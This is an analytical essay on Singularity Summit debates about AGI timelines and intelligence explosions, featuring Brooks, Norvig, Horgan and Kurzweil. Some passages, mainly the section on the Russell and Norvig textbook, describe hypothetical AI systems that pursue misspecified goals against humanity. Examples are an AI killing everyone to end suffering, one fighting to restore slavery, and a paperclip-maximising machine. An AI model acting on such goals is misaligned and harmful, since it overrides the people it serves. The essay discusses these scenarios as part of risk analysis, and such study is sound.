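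Yudkowsky spoke straight after Brooks and gave a reason why the last step might come with little warning. By Orban's account, he said that a billion operations per second could be enough for an intelligence explosion. Desktop computers could already do that in 2007. Nobody yet knew how to write the program, and he thought learning how might take another hundred years of science. If so, nobody could see the explosion coming by watching computers get faster. But a hundred years is also a long period in Brooks's sense, with plenty of time for the world to change.

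The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the risks of advanced AI, offers two further arguments for a fast last step. The first is that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, with minor changes to the brain. The FAQ therefore describes assuming that machines will need decades to get from chimpanzee to human level as "loading the dice." The second is that programs for the board game Go took eighteen years to get from worse than children to better than any human, but the last part, from never having won a professional game to champion, took six months.

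Brooks had a good answer about Go. In 2017 he visited DeepMind, the company that built the winning program, and his hosts told him that the program would have failed if the board had been changed from 19 by 19 to 18 by 18. A human champion would have adapted. So a machine can improve very quickly at one task without becoming generally intelligent. The evolutionary argument is harder to dismiss, though it assumes that the steps that were easy for evolution will also be easy for engineers.

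The best argument for Brooks's view is that the first superhuman machine would have to compete with other machines almost as capable. In the 2017 essay he wrote, "We will not suddenly be surprised by the existence of such super intelligences." Before a machine that wants to destroy humanity, there will be a somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent one, and before that some "really grumpy machines." People will have had years of practice with these earlier machines, and will have adapted both the machines and their surroundings.

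This answer works if the generations come slowly enough for people to learn from each one. Believers in an intelligence explosion deny that they will, and Brooks gave little evidence about how long the last few generations would take. His main evidence in 2017 was that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was a good reason to think the feedback loop had not started, but not evidence of how fast it would run. The comparison is also out of date, since AI systems now write and repair large programs. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had made "real progress," although he called the field narrow.

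Brooks also wrote in the essay that nobody had foreseen the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that transformed AI after 2012, and that other neglected lines of research might produce sudden jumps. He called such jumps isolated events and argued that no law determines how often they occur. This is a sensible objection to Kurzweil's forecasts, but it makes Brooks's confidence that nobody will be surprised harder to justify.

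### From "when" to "far, far further away"

Brooks had been friendly to his hosts in 2007, but in the 2017 essay he compared belief in the singularity to a religion, with uploading as its eternal life and 2029 as its day of salvation. He still thought AGI was possible in principle, and said he would never have gone into AI otherwise, but he thought it was "far, far further away" than most pundits did. He pointed out that biologists had known the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, and that a project to simulate the worm was still less than half finished. He suggested that uploading a human mind was a couple of centuries away.

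In a lecture at Oxford, Brooks (2018) also called the median dates from a survey of researchers, 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence, "very optimistic." He told the writer Martin Ford that AI had nothing "anywhere near as good as an insect," so he wasn't afraid of superintelligence arriving soon. The known extracts from the 2007 keynote contain no date for AGI, so it is unclear whether he had moved his forecast back or was stating it for the first time.

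The essay also explained why Brooks expected even successful inventions to spread slowly. The US Air Force planned to keep flying bombers dating from the early 1960s until at least 2040, and new factories still ran on controllers that imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s. An AI with the goal of turning the world into paper clips would have to wait for people to rewire equipment. Such delays are a strong reason to doubt that an AI could transform industry overnight, but they would do much less to slow an AI that is improving its own software in a data center.

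### A forecaster who marks his own work

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January 1 until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Most are labeled "no earlier than" a certain year, some also have a latest year, and a few are labeled "not in my lifetime," meaning not before 2050. He marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

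In his most recent annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. In late July, he settled seven more predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*: three about cars, two about robots and two about spaceflight. Six of these were "no earlier than" dates, and he judged them all safe. He conceded that he had been too optimistic in the seventh, which forecast that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026. Nineteen predictions remain open, nine about cars, seven about robots and AI, and three about space. None is due before 2030, and five are "not in my lifetime."

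The table lists some of the predictions most relevant to his 2007 argument, with Brooks's account of where each stands in 2026.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date given | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | large language models, 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | not before 2032 | Waymo comes close, with remote human help |
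| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | five cities in 2025, ten planned by the end of 2026 |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | not before 2026 | no demonstration |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | not before 2028 | no reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Robot that takes a package from a van to inside the front door | in use not before 2028 | no plausible demonstration |
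| Robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | not before 2048 | open |

Brooks's record is good, but the format makes it look better than it is. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens too soon, so it still counts as correct if the event happens decades late or never. Brooks acknowledges this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now considers wildly optimistic but expects to mark as "not wrong."

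The driverless taxi is the case where he looks too pessimistic. He acknowledges that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has a San Francisco service that "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out before 2032. He does not fully concede the point, because people in a control center advise the cars when they get stuck. That help matters, as a San Francisco power cut showed in December 2025. The cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the staff fell behind and the cars blocked intersections. But nobody sits at the wheel, and for passengers the service arrived several years before the date he gave in 2018. To his credit, he relaxed the definition in Waymo's favor when he judged the fifty-city prediction.

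The history of driverless taxis does, however, support Brooks's view that change would be gradual. A driverless van covered 20 kilometers of German freeway in 1987. Brooks rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and by August 2026 the company had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. It had pulled back from freeway driving that May after several safety incidents, and its cars had helped cause an hours-long traffic jam on July 4. Cities have had years to debate and regulate the cars.

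Home robots have progressed even more slowly. iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into houses, but Brooks knows of no home robot that can handle both clutter and a single step. He dismisses the dancing humanoids in company videos as "theater" because they have practiced each routine for that particular floor. He has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but his complaint is specific enough that a rival could refute it with one good demonstration in an ordinary house.

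Language models developed very differently. Brooks correctly predicted that the next big thing would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published the key paper, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models. In January 2026 he still described them as producing something that sounds like an answer, which is too dismissive of systems that can write working programs. Robotics is a good test of how fast machines spread through the physical world, but an intelligence explosion would depend mainly on intellectual abilities, and robotics is a poor test of how fast machines gain those.

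Brooks restated his case in August 2026 in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He wrote that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that even software usually takes twenty more to spread. Reshaping the economy, he argued, takes over fifty years of large-scale use, as it did with electricity and shipping containers, and only hype moves quickly. When a reader asked whether AI might be shortening these cycles, he replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology.

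This is an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, so it depends on AI being similar to those cases. Shipping containers never helped design better shipping containers. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without setting off an intelligence explosion, which gives Brooks's view some support. But the engineers still did much of the work, and Good was writing about a machine that could replace them.

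## Peter Norvig, 2007 and 2012: checking the claims against data

Peter Norvig opened the second day of the 2007 Summit, the morning after Brooks's keynote. He was Google's director of research and had headed the computational sciences division at NASA's Ames Research Center. He and Stuart Russell wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook in the field.

His talk, "The history and future of technological change," was about how to judge predictions. According to *Google and Continuous Improvement*, an attendee's blog post, Norvig said he was used to predicting improvements of 1 or 2 percent, while AGI forecasters were predicting 100 percent or more. Their forecasts also contradicted each other. Some expected AGI within ten years and others not for another hundred. Some thought everybody would be dead in a century, and others thought people would live to be 1,000.

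Norvig agreed with Brooks that the singularity would be a period rather than a single event. He asked the audience to imagine "artificial general space exploration" or "artificial general materials science." Materials science improves bit by bit until people look back and notice a big change, and he expected the same of AGI. The analogy has the same weakness as Brooks's comparison with shipping containers, because better materials don't do materials science, but Norvig also presented data.

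### Clarke's library

Norvig started with forecasts that had gone wrong. His example, according to Bailey, was Arthur C. Clarke's 1986 novel *The Songs of Distant Earth*, set about 1,500 years in the future. The sun is about to explode, and people must choose which books to send away on starships because their computers can hold only a few billion pages. Only one person at a time can search the collection, and an answer takes tens of seconds. Twenty years after the book came out, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of people at once, in tenths of a second.

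Clarke was imaginative and technically well informed, so the example is a good warning against trusting forecasts. But it is awkward for a skeptic, because Clarke expected far too little. Extending the growth curve for computer storage in 1986, as Kurzweil recommends, would have given a much better forecast. Norvig also picked the example because it was wrong, so it cannot show whether forecasters usually expect too much or too little. Showing that would take a list of predictions written down beforehand and scored afterwards, like the one Brooks started in 2018.

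### A century of steady growth

Norvig then said, according to Bailey, that global GDP had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century and showed no sign of accelerating. In Farber's (2007) account, *Google co-evolving with the Web*, Norvig was talking about American GDP and added that the same was true of growth worldwide.

The 1.6 percent is almost certainly growth per person, although it isn't labeled that way in either report. Growth of 1.6 percent a year multiplies output by about 4.9 in a century (1.016¹⁰⁰). World population nearly quadrupled in the twentieth century, so if total output had grown only 4.9-fold, the average person in 2000 would have been about a third richer than in 1900, which is far too little. If the figure is per person, total output grew about eighteenfold, or roughly 3 percent a year, which is plausible.

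Growth at this rate is exponential:

output after *t* years = starting output × 1.016^*t*

doubling time = ln 2 / ln 1.016 ≈ 43.7 years

An economy that starts at 1 reaches 2 after about 44 years, 4 after 87 and 8 after 131. Growth speeds up in absolute terms, since each doubling adds more than the one before, but every doubling takes the same time. Norvig looked for a rise in the growth rate itself, which would make the doublings come faster, and didn't find one.

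This is a fair test of the broad claim that technology produces more technology and so speeds up change. The century began with steam engines and ended with the internet. If inventions in general had been accelerating the whole economy, the growth rate should have risen.

The chart is a much poorer test of what happens next. In his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson treats economic history as a series of abrupt speedups and suggests that machine intelligence could cause another. He would expect a steady century between two speedups. Norvig has since made the similar observation that output was nearly flat for tens of thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. The chart also doesn't count against an intelligence explosion, since I. J. Good's argument predicts nothing unusual until somebody builds a machine that can do the research.

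Norvig also told the audience that average life expectancy had risen steadily without accelerating. That trend doesn't support the expectation of living to 1,000, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because much of the past century's gain came from preventing deaths in childhood and from infections, whereas Kurzweil was predicting treatments for aging.

Kurzweil, who took part in the Summit by video link, replied that his claims about acceleration were mostly about information technology. He added that GDP doesn't capture how much products have improved. Bailey considered this an excellent point and illustrated it with computer prices. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars. The cheapest new iMac in 2007 cost $1,149, about a seventh of that adjusted price, and a typical computer that year had something like 20,000 times as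 much memory as the Apple II.

The point about quality is weaker than Bailey thought. Government statisticians already try to adjust for better products, including computers. They surely miss a lot, but they always have. Electric light and antibiotics were also vastly better than what came before them, and GDP captured only part of their value. If statisticians miss about the same amount of growth in every decade, true growth has been faster than 1.6 percent all along but just as steady. Kurzweil needed to show that they were missing more growth over time, and he couldn't do that by comparing two computers.

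His other reply is better, since nobody disputed that chips were improving exponentially. But in making it, he also concedes that this improvement had not yet sped up the economy as a whole. A singularity is supposed to change everything, so at some point the acceleration has to show up outside the computer industry. Tyler Cowen raised the subject of slow growth again at the 2011 Summit.

### "Unlike previous"

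In his most original test, Norvig searched Google Scholar for papers since 1968 that contained both "AI" and "unlike previous," a phrase authors use to introduce what is new in their work. The blogger reports that Norvig couldn't tell the claims of one period from those of another and that he took this as a sign that AI was not on the verge of a major discovery.

He described the method more fully in a podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *Peter Norvig, Google’s Director of Research* (2020). He had divided the papers by decade, pulled out sentences such as "Unlike other systems, our system ..." and sorted the claimed breakthroughs by hand. This let him compare what researchers said they had achieved, and not only how often they boasted. He found them announcing many of the same breakthroughs as twenty years earlier and concluded, "We still don't know what we're doing."

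The search was a clever way to detect hype, but the forecast Norvig drew from it proved wrong within about five years. In 2012 a neural network beat other image recognition methods by a wide margin, setting off the deep learning boom. The search missed neural networks because it could find only ideas that researchers thought were new, and neural networks were an old idea.

Around 1981, when Norvig was a graduate student at Berkeley, Geoffrey Hinton gave a talk there about neural networks. Norvig and his friends were so impressed that they built one. It solved some toy problems but ran for two days on a real one without settling on an answer, and they went back to their usual methods. He told Gradient Dissent that with the computers of 2020, it would probably have finished in five seconds. He thought computing power mattered more to the eventual success of neural networks than new data or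 better algorithms.

If he is right, no search for new ideas could have found this breakthrough, because it depended on faster chips. Kurzweil's curves at least gave a reason to retry methods that had once been too slow, though they didn't show which ones would work.

Brooks asked from the audience whether anything unexpected had emerged from Google's huge systems. Norvig said that Google had set out to copy and index the web as though it were an outside observer, but then found that people were changing their websites to rank higher. Google changed its methods in response, and people changed their websites again. This fits Brooks's keynote, in which he complained about forecasters who add one new machine to the world and leave everything else as it is.

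The blogger came away thinking that Google would stick to steady improvements and leave AGI to others, and suggested that investors take note. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, the AGI company Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010.

### Six requirements for AGI

Norvig thought people would recognize AGI only in hindsight, but he did offer a list of what it would need. Farber and the blogger give the same six items:

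1. probabilistic first-order logic
2. hierarchical representation and problem solving, for example going from pixels to lines, from lines to faces, and from faces to people in a crowd
3. learning over both of these
4. lots of data to learn from
5. online operation, meaning that the system keeps updating as new data comes in
6. efficiency

First-order logic is a formal language for describing objects, their properties and the relations between them. Its great advantage is that one rule can cover any number of objects:

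for every *x*, if *x* is a pedestrian and *x* is in the road, the car must stop

In ordinary first-order logic, each such statement is either true or false. The probabilistic version attaches a degree of belief, so a program can assign an 80 percent probability to *x* being a pedestrian and still use the rule. This was a reasonable goal in 2007, because logic alone handles uncertainty badly, and a simple probability model with a fixed list of variables can't state a rule that covers new objects.

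Norvig returned to the Summit in October 2012 with a talk called "Channeling the Flood of Data." That summer, Google researchers, working with colleagues at Stanford, had reported training a neural network on 10 million unlabeled still images from YouTube videos. One of its artificial neurons came to respond strongly to human faces, and another to the faces of cats.

The network met some of Norvig's six requirements from 2007 very well. Its layers formed the sort of hierarchy he had described, and it learned that hierarchy from a great deal of data. It was weak on the last two requirements, since it stopped learning when training ended and needed 16,000 processor cores for that training. It had no first-order logic.

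Norvig eventually dropped the logic requirement. He told Gradient Dissent that his generation had been "seduced" by first-order logic because its theory of inference was so good. The theory works in mathematics, where people can define a triangle exactly and then reason about all triangles. It fails for a car approaching a pedestrian on a sidewalk. The car's sensors provide only a cloud of points, so the object might not be a pedestrian. Every sidewalk is also different, and the categories are vague.

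Probabilities help with the uncertainty about the object, but not with the vagueness. A program can use a number to express how unsure it is whether a shape is a person or a mailbox. It is much harder to list in advance everything that counts as being "in the road," or every situation in which the rule about stopping should not apply. Norvig gave a similar example about a mountain of sand. Taking away one grain leaves a mountain, but that rule fails if it is applied forever, even though the same step-by-step reasoning is safe for whole numbers. People learn both the rule and how far to trust it, but he didn't know how to teach the second part to a computer.

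Norvig still wanted systems that could extract something abstract from patterns and reason ahead a little, "as long as I don't take it too seriously." He liked a theorem-proving system in which a neural network picks the hundred or so most relevant axioms out of a million, and a conventional program then searches for a proof.

Language models later surprised Norvig. In *AGI Is Here*, a Digital Disruption interview from around 2025, he recalled beginning graduate work on language in 1980. He thought then that researchers had some grasp of grammar and word meanings, and that the hard part would be figuring out what goes on in the head. Then engineers built models with very little in the "head" except a general ability to pay attention and learn, trained them on billions of words, and it worked. He said nobody had really anticipated this, himself included. His 2007 list had included "learning"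 and "lots of data", but he had underestimated how much they could do without the list's first item.

### Human extinction in the textbook

Norvig had doubts about acceleration, but he also wrote about the dangers of AI in the textbook, which has had four editions that he dates to 1995, 2002, 2009 and 2020. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) and a LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, both quote the 2009 edition at length. The book lists six risks of developing AI. Five of them, including unemployment and a loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each. The last, that success in AI "might mean the end of the human race," gets three and a half pages.

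Russell and Norvig describe three ways an AI system might be more dangerous than ordinary software. It may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defense system falsely detects an attack and launches a counterattack. It may pursue a badly chosen goal. For example, an AI with the goal of minimizing human suffering could conclude that the best solution is to kill everyone, because people would suffer even in paradise. Or it may learn behavior that nobody intended, which they consider the most serious case. They quote Good on the intelligence explosion when discussing this third danger.

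The book cites several Summit speakers. It cites Vernor Vinge and Kurzweil on the singularity, and 2008 papers by Yudkowsky and Omohundro on the danger. Its opening chapter also cites a book on AGI co-edited by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. All five had spoken at a Summit by the end of 2008, according to MIRI's archive, and Omohundro and Yudkowsky were on the program with Norvig in 2007.

The standard AI textbook already listed human extinction as a risk four years before the first Summit. *Philosophical Foundations*, the corresponding chapter of the 2002 edition, has the same item at the end of its list of risks. The 2009 edition added a discussion of the new papers, which Russell and Norvig could have found without attending any conference.

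One passage does suggest a closer connection. At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky asked the audience what values the ancient Greeks would have given an AI, and pointed out that such a machine would have blocked a civilization that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. Russell and Norvig make the same argument with a later date. They imagine a powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the day, which would now be fighting to bring back slavery and end women's right to vote. Norvig may have heard the argument at the Summit, or he or Russell may have read it in Yudkowsky's work.

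They may also have misread Yudkowsky. They present his proposal as a problem of "mechanism design," the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good collective result, and say that AI systems should evolve under checks and balances. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that Yudkowsky did not see the problem that way. Another thought the wording was loose because the book is for beginners. The first reader answered that they explain mechanism design for about five pages in the same book, so they must have either misunderstood Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him. That seems right. The distinction matters because having several machines restrain one another is a different safeguard from giving a single machine the right values.

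Russell and Norvig took the danger seriously without accepting the singularity. *Technological singularity*, an encyclopedia article, credits them with observing that improvement in a technology usually follows an S-curve, speeding up at first and then leveling off. In the 2020 edition, the chapter is titled "Philosophy, Ethics, and Safety of AI," according to *Lecture 27*, a course page based on the book. Norvig told Gradient Dissent that the old chapter was mostly about puzzles such as whether a computer can really understand Chinese, while the new one concentrated on "much more important issues" such as unfairness and autonomous weapons.

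### AGI without a singularity

In the same 2020 interview, the host, Lukas Biewald, asked Norvig whether he expected AI to become better than humans at everything and then keep improving. "Not really," he replied. He said the singularity is in the eye of the beholder. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth seems to be taking off right now, but on logarithmic paper it is a straight line, with nothing special about today.

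Hofstadter had made much the same point in 2006. It has the same limit in both cases because, as Biewald pointed out, a straight line still crosses human level sooner or later. Norvig accepted that it might "eventually," and joked that he was older than Biewald, so he didn't have to predict as far ahead.

Norvig then admitted that he would bet against one forecaster of big changes, even though that person's past predictions had probably been better than his own, so perhaps he should bet the other way. The transcript marks the name as inaudible, but it could well be Kurzweil, whom Norvig had just mentioned.

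In October 2023, Norvig and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that language models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

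They used "general" to mean that a model can handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, several kinds of input and dozens of languages. It can also pick up a new task from an instruction or a few examples, including tasks its designers never thought of. Deep Blue, by contrast, could only play chess. They acknowledged that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but said that fixing every flaw would amount to building a superintelligence, which was "a whole other project."

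The comparison with ENIAC is helpful but incomplete. Any general-purpose computer can do whatever computation another can, given enough memory and time. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cited a related result that neural networks can in principle approximate any function a computer can compute. This result means that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anybody will find it by training a language model on more text.

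Much of the argument that followed was about the definition of AGI. *Position* (2023), a paper on how to measure progress toward AGI, uses the term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and mentions the essay as asserting that current models are AGIs. The models of 2023 were general in Norvig's sense well before they met that standard. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who spoke at the 2009 Summit, was scornful. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), he recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently once thought computer vision could be solved in a summer. Past false alarms are a good reason for caution, but they can't show whether this claim is wrong. Johnson reports that, more recently, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived.

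Norvig changed his mind less than his announcement suggests. He said in 2007 that people would recognize AGI only in hindsight, and the essay predicts that decades from now people will look back on these models as the first AGIs. He still rejects the idea of a sudden leap. He told Digital Disruption that people in 1990 would all have called a present-day chatbot AGI if they had been shown one, but that people now resist the name because it came gradually. He did change his view of what training on huge amounts of text could achieve, and he attributes that to seeing it work.

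In the essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also give a technical reason to expect gradual change. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, but they cite research showing that this can result from how people score a test. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of perfect answers rises from 3 percent to 33 percent to 77 percent. Counting only perfect answers can therefore make steady improvement on each digit look like a sudden jump.

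This is a good argument against mysterious leaps in ability, but it does less to rule out sudden effects. Many real tasks give no partial credit. A program that has to carry out fifty steps without a mistake will fail almost every time until its error rate per step gets low enough, and then its success rate will rise quickly. If one of those tasks is designing a better AI system, smooth progress in skill could still have sudden effects.

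Norvig's more recent argument against a sudden takeoff is that the leading AI groups have stayed roughly level. He doesn't believe that one team will find a trick that makes its model twice as good in a week, then twice as good again in a day, then in an hour. But parity so far is weak evidence of what would happen once machines could do most of the research themselves.

Asked about danger, Norvig accepted the description "gentle optimism." He expects bad things to happen but thinks the good will outweigh them. He worries about misinformation, inequality, and small groups that can use powerful tools to do great harm. He has joined an AI safety board at Underwriters Laboratories, which began certifying electrical goods when the public feared electrocution. He hopes such independent bodies can move faster than governments.

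He also returned to his GDP chart. He said the American line for the past hundred years is still nearly straight, with only the Great Depression and the Second World War standing out. Personal computers don't show up, though he conceded that GDP may be "measuring the wrong thing in certain ways," which was part of Kurzweil's reply in 2007. His explanation for their absence was that a spreadsheet could add up an accountant's numbers but couldn't decide which column each belonged in, which was most of the job. AI may be the first tool that can help with that part.

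Norvig now thinks economic growth could speed up. China grew at about 10 percent a year in the 1990s by adopting several decades of technology at once, and he could see a case for AI having a similar effect. At that rate an economy doubles in a little over seven years. But China was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and a country at the technological frontier would need AI to keep producing new technology. Norvig recalled a meeting where economists and AI researchers estimated what GDP growth would be in about twenty years. The median was roughly 10 percent, but answers ranged from 1,000 percent to the destruction of civilization.

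## John Horgan against Ray Kurzweil, 2008

At the third Summit, in San Jose on October 25, 2008, Ray Kurzweil debated the science journalist John Horgan. Horgan thought the singularity was a fantasy, whereas Hofstadter, Brooks and Norvig had disputed how soon or how suddenly it would come but had all seen some merit in the idea. Glenn Zorpette, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, moderated. He was hardly neutral, since he had published Horgan's attack on the singularity that June alongside one of his own.

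Horgan had argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that the age of great discoveries was over, and had written *The Undiscovered Mind* about how the mind resists explanation. He had once been more hopeful about AI. Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?* (2021) quotes him recalling that AI "seemed ascendant" when he started out at IEEE Spectrum, which ran a special issue on how AI would transform the world. His June 2008 article for the magazine is the most likely reason he was invited to the Summit.

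### The IEEE Spectrum special report

The article was part of IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity. In his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Zorpette said he had mostly chosen writers who had neither embraced the idea nor rejected it in public. Rodney Brooks wrote about machine intelligence, and Robin Hanson wrote about economic speedups. The nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold each criticized part of the vision. Steven Pinker dismissed the whole idea in a short comment, and Vernor Vinge wrote the closing piece.

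Zorpette asked why a mere journalist should doubt Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." That is a weak argument, but he had better ones. He thought believers extrapolated trends too far and misunderstood neuroscience, and he noticed that they expected the major breakthroughs just in time to save their own lives.

But Zorpette also wrote that the brain is a "very odd computer" and that machines would one day reproduce everything it does, including consciousness. The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) agreed in their article that conscious machines would come "eventually." So the main disagreement with Kurzweil in the report was about timing. Zorpette pointed out that a machine that becomes conscious in 400 years would not help somebody who hopes to escape death.

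### The missing neural code

Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, largely conceded Kurzweil's forecast for hardware. He repeated the believers' usual estimate of the brain's computing power:

10¹⁵ connections × 10 signals per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second

This figure matches the upper limit Kurzweil gave in 2006. IBM's Blue Gene/P could in principle reach 3 × 10¹⁵, and Horgan correctly accepted that some supercomputer would pass 10¹⁶ within a decade.

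Horgan denied that such a computer would be any closer to having a mind. A computer needs software, and Horgan called the brain's software the neural code, the rules that turn the electrical pulses of nerve cells into perceptions, memories and intentions. John Holland had made a similar complaint about software in 2000. Horgan added a detailed account of how little neuroscientists knew.

He described the rival theories at length in his 2016 update of the article, Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. The oldest is the rate code. In the 1930s, the British neurobiologist Edgar Adrian found that sensory neurons from frogs and eels fire faster when the stimulus is stronger, up to about 200 times a second. Other researchers suspect that the brain also uses a temporal code, in which the exact timing of the pulses matters.

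A neuron that can either fire (1) or stay silent (0) at each of six moments might produce the sequence 010101 or 100011. Each contains three pulses, so they mean the same thing in a rate code but can mean different things in a temporal code. The rate code allows seven messages, from no pulses to six, whereas the temporal code allows 2⁶, or 64. A researcher who doesn't know which code a neuron uses therefore can't say how much information it sends or what that information means.

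There are also population codes, in which the message depends on many neurons firing together. Christof Koch, who later spoke at the 2011 Summit, told Horgan there might be no universal code.

Horgan drew two further objections from the British neurobiologist Steven Rose. Rose suspects that the brain also computes with genes, hormones and other chemistry, so counting pulses may underestimate its power by many orders of magnitude. But even a millionfold underestimate would delay Kurzweil's hardware date by only about twenty doublings of computing power.

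Rose's other objection is that every brain is different. He imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus go by. The recording would not reveal what he feels, because his response depends on his whole history, including nearly being run over by a bus as a child. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon read or copy a particular person's mind, but it does little to show that engineers can't build an intelligent machine, which wouldn't need a particular person's memories.

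Horgan may have been less pessimistic about the code than he sounded on stage. In an answer published in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* in January 2008, the writer, very probably Horgan, is "cautiously optimistic" that scientists will crack it within a few decades. That timeline is not very different from Kurzweil's, who expected them to finish reverse-engineering the brain by 2030, according to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010).

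### What Kurzweil replied

On stage, Horgan listed fields in which progress had been flat: nuclear fusion, the fight against infectious disease, cancer, gene therapy and mental illness. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology grows exponentially. He said fields do so once they become information technologies, and that medicine was becoming one. This account comes from *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008), a blog post by an attendee who thought Kurzweil had answered well.

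Kurzweil's reply works for AI, which is plainly an information technology, but it is much weaker for medicine, where Horgan's examples were most relevant. Kurzweil needed a way to tell in advance which fields would speed up. If a field counts as an information technology only after it has started growing exponentially, the rule can't be proven wrong and predicts nothing.

He did make one such prediction at the same Summit. According to The Daily Grail, he called solar energy an information technology and said it was eight doublings, or about ten years, from meeting nearly all the world's energy needs. The forecast was badly wrong. Solar output grew more than a hundredfold over the next sixteen years, but in 2024 solar still supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity.

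Horgan and Kurzweil barely addressed each other's arguments about the brain. Grossman (2008) reported in *Will machines outsmart man?*, for the Guardian, that Horgan asked whether the neural code behind human reasoning would run on a different material. Kurzweil answered that the key was "amplifying intelligence." He predicted that a machine that had emotional intelligence and could pass the Turing test would convince people it was conscious, but he admitted that this would not be a philosophical demonstration.

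Horgan was asking about the mechanism of thought, and Kurzweil was predicting how machines would behave and how people would react to them. Both could have been right, since a machine could pass the Turing test in 2029 while neuroscientists still had no idea how the brain produces a thought. Horgan also aimed many of his arguments at mind uploading, which an intelligence explosion doesn't require.

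Kurzweil answered the neural code problem more directly on other occasions. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he said that the spatial resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. He compared this to gene sequencing, which took fifteen years for HIV but only 31 days for the SARS virus. Better scans, he said, would let researchers model one brain region after another and work out the principles of each.

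But a sharper picture of the wiring doesn't show what the signals mean, as the slow progress of the worm simulation that Brooks cited suggests. At the 2008 Summit, Dharmendra Modha of IBM described a simulation on the scale of a rat's cortex, with 55 million neurons and 442 billion connections. Grossman reports that Modha did not think he had made a rat brain. His group had simplified the biology and was using the simulation to look for the brain's principles. This closely matched Kurzweil's plan, but the work also shows that having enough computing power to simulate the neurons did not reveal those principles.

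Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome contains it. Horgan quoted him in *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 Scientific American piece, as saying that the compressed genome is only about 50 million bytes and that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears." The size is plausible, since the genome's 3 billion or so letters take up about 750 million bytes at two bits each, and much of the sequence is repetitive. Horgan replied that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding deeper levels of complexity.

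Both points can be true, because a short set of instructions can produce something very complex, and working backward from the result to the instructions can be very hard. The biologist PZ Myers accused Kurzweil that summer of planning to derive the brain from the genome. Kurzweil denied it. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes his reply that researchers would combine studies of single neurons, scans of their connections and studies of neural clusters.

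Kurzweil returned for the 2009 Summit, where he gave two talks and some closing remarks on the first day. According to a blogger for The New Atlantis, he said in those remarks that nobody expected to copy a brain and simply call the result AI, and that the point of the engineering was to learn how intelligence works. The blogger objected that Kurzweil had never explained how copying a brain's small parts would reveal its larger principles, which is close to Horgan's complaint.

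The next day Kurzweil gave a talk called "Critics of the singularity." The New Atlantis reports that he listed things computers now did that people had once said they could not do. He called such objections arguments from incredulity and added that people stop being impressed by an achievement as soon as they understand it. He also answered those who, like Bill Joy, wanted to give up dangerous technologies. He said this would sacrifice great benefits, require a totalitarian government to enforce it, and drive the research underground.

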